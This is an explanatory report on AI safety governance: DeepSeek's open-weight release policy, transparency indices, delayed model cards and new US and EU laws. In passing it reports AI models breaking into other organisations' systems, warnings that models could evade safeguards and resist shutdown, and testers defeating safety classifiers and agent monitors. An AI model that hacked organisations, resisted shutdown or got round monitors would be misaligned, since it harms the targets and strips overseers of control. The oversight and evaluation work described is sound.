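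Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website and API (the connection through which other software uses the model) does not automatically allow the company to publish the weights for download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model while keeping the weights to itself, as most American developers do. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists pausing the release, substituting another version and removing the dangerous abilities among the company's options if it considers the remaining risk unacceptable.

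Outsiders will have trouble checking any of this. DeepSeek records the safety margin internally and bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts but doesn't have to.

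DeepSeek has allowed some outside scrutiny. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate the August version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia published the assessment on 25 November, about a week before the policy came out. The policy also promises a model card with every general-purpose model, a notable change because Chinese developers have seldom published safety tests.

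So far, these changes concern publication. As Exame notes, DeepSeek hasn't closed any model or stopped distributing its models openly. The policy will change access only if DeepSeek withholds weights it would otherwise have published.

### How a rival's release can lower a model's level

Because the levels compare DeepSeek's models with other companies' models, a model can move to a lower level without becoming any safer. Suppose DeepSeek has two candidate models that score 60 and 82 on a test of hacking ability. The table shows how other companies' releases would change the candidates' levels, assuming DeepSeek updates its comparison whenever a stronger model appears.

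| Situation | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Candidate scoring 60 | Candidate scoring 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 55 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| A rival publishes weights scoring 65 | 65 | 80 | L1 | L3 |
| Another rival offers a closed model scoring 90 | 65 | 90 | L1 | L2 |

After the first release, DeepSeek could publish the weaker candidate without the committee's approval. After the second release, the stronger candidate would have to meet L2's conditions, though nobody has published the weights of a model nearly as capable. So an American company could make it easier for DeepSeek to publish dangerous weights by selling access to a better model that nobody can download.

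There is a reasonable argument for the first of these effects. If attackers can already download a model that scores 65, another that scores 60 gives them little they didn't have. OpenAI made a similar comparison in August 2025, before it published its gpt-oss weights. Its researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and found that it added little to what existing open-weight models could do. DeepSeek may have learned from that work, but the idea is obvious enough that DeepSeek could have thought of it independently.

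The argument is much weaker for the second effect, because a closed model that blocks dangerous requests doesn't give attackers the same abilities as downloadable weights. The argument also works poorly over a series of releases, because each company can say its model is only slightly more capable than the last one published, until the total increase is large. DeepSeek's red lines should prevent this if they are fixed, since the company promises not to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable, however many similar models exist. But L1 models apparently don't need the detailed comparison with those lines, so a dangerous model could receive the least scrutiny because someone else had already carelessly released a similar one.

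Restraint by rivals would have the opposite effect. Suppose DeepSeek's best model scores 76 in hacking and its successors improve by two points a month. If the leading companies pause and the frontier stays at 80, DeepSeek reaches L3 in two months and must justify publishing its weights, whereas it never reaches L3 if the frontier also rises by two points a month. A pause at Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore make DeepSeek's rules stricter even if nobody at DeepSeek found their warnings convincing.

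How much this matters depends on which models DeepSeek uses for comparison. According to 赵, DeepSeek compares its models with the strongest downloadable ones and with the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces. It is unlikely to be able to test a model such as Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations can use. If it leaves such models out, it will underestimate the frontier, and its models will reach L3 sooner.

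### The other Chinese developers and the export proposal

DeepSeek was following several Chinese companies that had already made concrete changes. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's recent models also had weaker offensive cyber abilities, and it released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. Alibaba still publishes weights for some models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to a 4 December TechNode report.

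The companies may have been responding to their government more than to anyone's warning. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The ministry might also restrict the overseas use of language models that it considers "world-leading". A company that wants foreign customers has good reason to make its models worse at hacking, whatever it thinks about the danger. A month is probably enough to suppress some abilities in a nearly finished model, but not to train a new one from scratch.

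Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the export proposal. That looks rather like a smaller version of what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, except that Z.AI went on to publish the model. The proposal therefore can't explain all the caution, though Z.AI may have expected new rules.

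Officials had been signalling concern for some time, but they also wanted companies to keep their models open. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. One would expect a company trying to satisfy both demands to keep weights open by default and restrict the most dangerous ones.

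In September, the Chinese government's standards committee TC260 also released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which formally warned for the first time that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. A Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of this change in attitude. The article offers no evidence from DeepSeek, though the timing fits and both the framework and the policy address loss of control. The framework is at most one of several likely causes.

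European rules may have influenced the text more directly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, classifies nearly the same four areas as systemic risks and defines loss of control in almost the same words. DeepSeek very probably drew on the code or on something derived from it. This doesn't show that European regulators caused DeepSeek to restrict its weights, since a company that writes a policy for its own reasons will often borrow from an existing one.

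DeepSeek's stated reasoning gives some support to the idea that warnings influence developers. According to IT之家, its policy says a growing body of research suggests the most advanced models may be capable of causing systemic harm. This is the closest DeepSeek came to crediting published findings, but many such documents open with a similar general remark.

In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The face-analysis companies responded best to audits that named them, and DeepSeek now had a similar reason to show that it was doing something. The CrowdStrike finding is a more plausible prompt for the policy than Anthropic's or OpenAI's statements of 30 November, which Chinese reports mentioned alongside it. DeepSeek would have had only three days after those statements to write 12 pages of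 rules and set up a committee, and Concordia had finished its evaluation before they appeared.

Withholding its best weights could help or hurt DeepSeek commercially. Business customers would depend more on its cloud service, as Inc. Russia points out, and that could be profitable. But many customers chose DeepSeek because they could run its models on their own computers and keep their data there, and they could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. The risk of losing them gives DeepSeek a reason to keep publishing its weights, but that reason weakens each time one of those competitors withholds a model, as Alibaba has already done with its flagship.

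## Model cards in practice, and the laws that now stand behind them

DeepSeek's promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose model matches the stated practice of its American rivals. American developers have sometimes published cards late or not at all, and until recently hardly any law required them to publish them on time.

### Scoring what companies disclose

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked what AI companies tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition. Researchers give each company a point for each of 100 pieces of information it adequately discloses about itself and its flagship model. Of the 100 items, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself and its release; and 36 concern how people use it. Two researchers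 score each item independently, and the company can then respond.

| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public information | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The editions are too different to compare directly, even though they seem to show companies becoming more open and then closing up again. The 2025 edition kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, added 55 new ones and reworked the rest, making several harder. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

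Scores also depended on who prepared the reports, because a company can reveal things that no outsider could find. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged about 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. Counting only companies that wrote their own, the average has fallen about four points since 2024, rather than 17. This comparison may understate the decline, since the more secretive companies may have been the ones that stopped writing reports. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, so some of the decline is probably real. OpenAI, for example, named its cloud provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

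There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition yet. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published on 13 October, still reported the 2025 results.

Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and reported the results when they released it, while 12 published tests of what their models could do. Other companies may have tested for risks privately, but private tests earn no points. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, whereas reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely.

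### What being scored changed

The index clearly changes what companies publish. In 2024, they revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 items. In 2025, after the researchers sent them draft scores, they clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 items, and their scores rose by almost ten points. The companies were replying to the researchers' own questions, so it is hard to think of another explanation.

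The researchers also credit the index with some new disclosures about how companies protect model weights from theft. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would adopt certain security practices. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about it. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections.

But a company that describes a security measure for the index may have built it for other reasons. Most items reward a company for writing down what it already does, and only a few, such as running a bug bounty or having a whistleblower policy, might require it to do something new. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and almost all of its answers followed the format of the examples the researchers had supplied. Its openness is admirable, but it isn't evidence that IBM trained or tested its models differently.

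The largest developers also seem to feel little pressure to score well. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Companies can also refuse to take part, and the number submitting reports fell from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy.

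The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on their safety practices as well as on what they publish, so it comes closer to measuring conduct. No company received more than a C+ in the summer of 2026. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the Institute's survey, and that Mistral, which came last, said the method didn't suit its approach to developing models. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. Poor grades didn't prevent this, though the companies might have weakened their commitments further if nobody had been grading them.

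Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that companies wrote fuller safety frameworks that year as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law influenced them more than the index's grades did. It also criticizes the frameworks for having "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

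### Three late or missing cards

In 2025, three leading developers released important models without a card.

| Model | Public release | What the developer published, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | A short model card, 16 April | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card, but some test results on a website, 14 May | 30 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | A model card, 20 August | 42 days |

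Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available, but within days anyone could use the model for free. Google published the card about two months before the model formally left its preview stage, so press criticism may well have hurried it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found the card meagre and saw a race to the bottom. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. In September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported worries in civil society that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its commitments because of a novel way of releasing models. Hersey's summary names no model, but calling a widely available model experimental would fit that description.

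OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for showing what testing it had done. OpenAI published some results a month later, when it added the model to ChatGPT and opened a web page for safety tests. Anthropic's tests of GPT-4.1 that summer showed that a model behind the frontier can still have faults its users would want to know about.

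The best-known complaints about Grok 4 came from employees of xAI's competitors, including Boaz Barak at OpenAI and Samuel Marks at Anthropic. They had an obvious interest in criticising a rival, but they also knew what a developer could reasonably be expected to publish. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous abilities, but xAI didn't publish the results until it released the model card, about five weeks after the complaints. In September, xAI released Grok 4 Fast with a model card.

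All three models stayed available while their cards were missing. Complaints probably hastened Google's card and may have led xAI to publish more promptly afterwards, but these changes affected only the timing of publication. A card published six weeks after launch comes too late to influence the decision to launch or to warn people who used the model in the meantime.

### Where the 3.6% figure comes from

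In October 2026, news outlets around the world reported that Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6% of their models. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, and most readers learned of it through Reuters. Baptista reports in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, a French version of the Reuters story, that the firm examined 857 models released by nine companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the story doesn't explain the remaining 13.

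The percentage is so low partly because of how the firm counted. According to the news site Arab48, the total included 116 research models, and the firm did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. Suppose a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests only of the largest. SemiAnalysis would count one model in eight, or 12.5%, whereas the company would earn the point on the Transparency Index, which covers only the flagship. The 3.6% therefore can't be compared with the index's four companies out of 13. SemiAnalysis also warned against using its percentages to rank companies by safety.

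The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* notes that there was no comparable figure for American developers either. The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more worrying because it doesn't depend on how one counts versions. The review ended before DeepSeek promised its model cards and before Concordia published its assessment of V4 Pro.

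Outside evaluators have supplied some of the test results that developers don't publish. Z.AI published no results for its GLM-5.2 model on tests of hacking ability, but CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested it and found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. In China, the state-linked research institute CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI) in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute reports most of its results anonymously. A developer can still fix a fault if the institute reports it privately, but when results are anonymous, customers don't know which company to press.

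### Why launch day is a poor deadline

If a company can't release a model without a card, it has a strong reason to finish the card quickly, even if the card is poor. Launches are already hurried, and safety staff may have to choose between investigating an odd result and finishing the card on time.

A company may also look less closely for faults. Suppose an optional test takes no time to run but has a 20% chance of finding a problem that would delay the launch by 30 days. Running it would delay the launch by six days on average. A manager who cares only about the launch date will skip it, and the card will look better as a result. Florida's use of OpenAI's own warnings in court must have strengthened the temptation to skip such tests. Requiring companies to publish their findings doesn't help much unless someone also decides what they must test for.

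A launch card also doesn't cover a model that the company is using privately. The research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, for example, would never have had one. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, outsiders learn about its risks three months late. With a report every three months on all models in use, they would wait about six weeks on average. Tying requirements to release could even encourage a company to keep its best model private.

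Regular reports have the opposite weakness, because a company could release a model just after one report and say nothing about it until the next, so it makes sense to require both. California and the European Union each ask for some information about internal use, but neither specifies what companies must make public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap. Charnock and colleagues would like to know, for example, how long models work without human direction and what share of the changes to a company's training process an expert reviews. They accept that some disclosures could intensify competition. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same.

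### What the new rules add

The table shows what could happen if a developer published a danger and then ignored it.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Possible consequence | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Fine of up to $1 million per violation, if the developer's own framework required it to act | A public complaint, but no known fine |
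| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 for general-purpose models | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or an order to reduce the risk or withdraw the model | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Not yet possible |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | An annual outside audit may find that the developer broke the rules | None known |
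| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No legal penalty | Not enforceable |
| Embedded evaluators | Early trials and promises | The evaluators may publish their findings or complain to the board, if their contract allows it | Not enforceable |

### California's binding frameworks

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, and is stricter for those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that these larger companies must publish a safety framework and are legally bound to follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. A delay like xAI's with Grok 4 could therefore be illegal today, and OpenAI couldn't avoid publishing a report just by saying that a model was less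 capable than its best one, because the requirement depends on how much computing power went into the model.

A company now breaks the law if it announces that its model has reached a threshold but doesn't apply the safeguard it promised in its framework. The law doesn't require it to act on a rival's warning, or on a danger its framework leaves out. Conditions in a framework still apply, including the one that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a risky model. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the promises in a framework are now legally binding, a company's lawyers have good reason to recommend vaguer ones.

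The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the stricter rules, takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in less than 18 hours. If it expected to lose a week's revenue by delaying a model, it would be cheaper to release the model and pay one fine. Bad publicity or a later lawsuit could cost it much more than the fine.

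Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also act independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that this model could. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI does not seem to have been fined, and it kept selling the model.

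This was a much stronger kind of complaint than those of 2025, because the critics could point to a legal duty. But the dispute was about the meaning of one sentence that OpenAI itself had written in the framework. The Midas Project also couldn't sue the company under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the fines.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European rules are broader. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must assess a model's risks before they put it on the market and report the results to the European AI Office. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template companies can adapt, has a company begin this work when pre-training starts and repeat it at least every six months for its most capable model on the market, with some exceptions. The code also generally calls for outside evaluators to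 test new frontier models and recommends giving the evaluators at least 20 business days before release, which should ease the launch-day rush.

The Commission can impose much larger fines than California. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million, or 300 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so a warning from outside a company could in principle lead to an order against it. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or had a model withdrawn in the first four months, but that is too short a time to conclude that it won't.

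The rules have already changed some documents. For example, Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation, one of the risks in the code, to its safety framework. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show in some other way that it complies, and the AI Office may ask it more questions. But the full model reports go to regulators, and the public may see only a summary.

Much the same is true of incident reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours and require more detailed frameworks. Yet the incidents that most clearly affected other developers in 2026 might not have qualified as critical safety incidents in California. The state's categories include deaths or injuries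 caused by loss of control, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. Google said Gemini did no damage when it broke into three companies.

If OpenAI had reported its models' attack on Hugging Face confidentially, and only to a state agency, Anthropic would have had little reason to search its own records unless the agency passed the news on.

Illinois is trying to solve a different problem, which is that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its promises. SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. An auditor could have checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the safeguards OpenAI's framework called for, which critics had to infer from a system card. But a compliance audit won't show whether the rules are strict enough, and a yearly audit could easily come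 after the company had replaced the model.

### The White House accord and evaluators inside companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called superintelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. An auditor might find that a company had ignored its own warning, but the accord is voluntary, so the government couldn't fine the company or stop a release because of that finding.

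Outside testers can get results without legal powers if a company wants their help. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers examine unreleased versions of their classifiers. The testers found several ways around the safeguards, including prompts that defeated them on almost any subject, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. This account comes largely from the companies, but the testers' access was a real change, and it came before the public knew about the faults.

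Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, go further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

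These visits were useful, but neither was designed to decide whether a model should be released. Both companies have since promised fuller access. The paper recommends permanent assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Companies could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. They would have to say which recommendations they would follow. Evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government body.

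At present, companies don't have to accept any of these terms. If a company ignores what an embedded evaluator finds, the evaluator can tell the public only what its contract allows.
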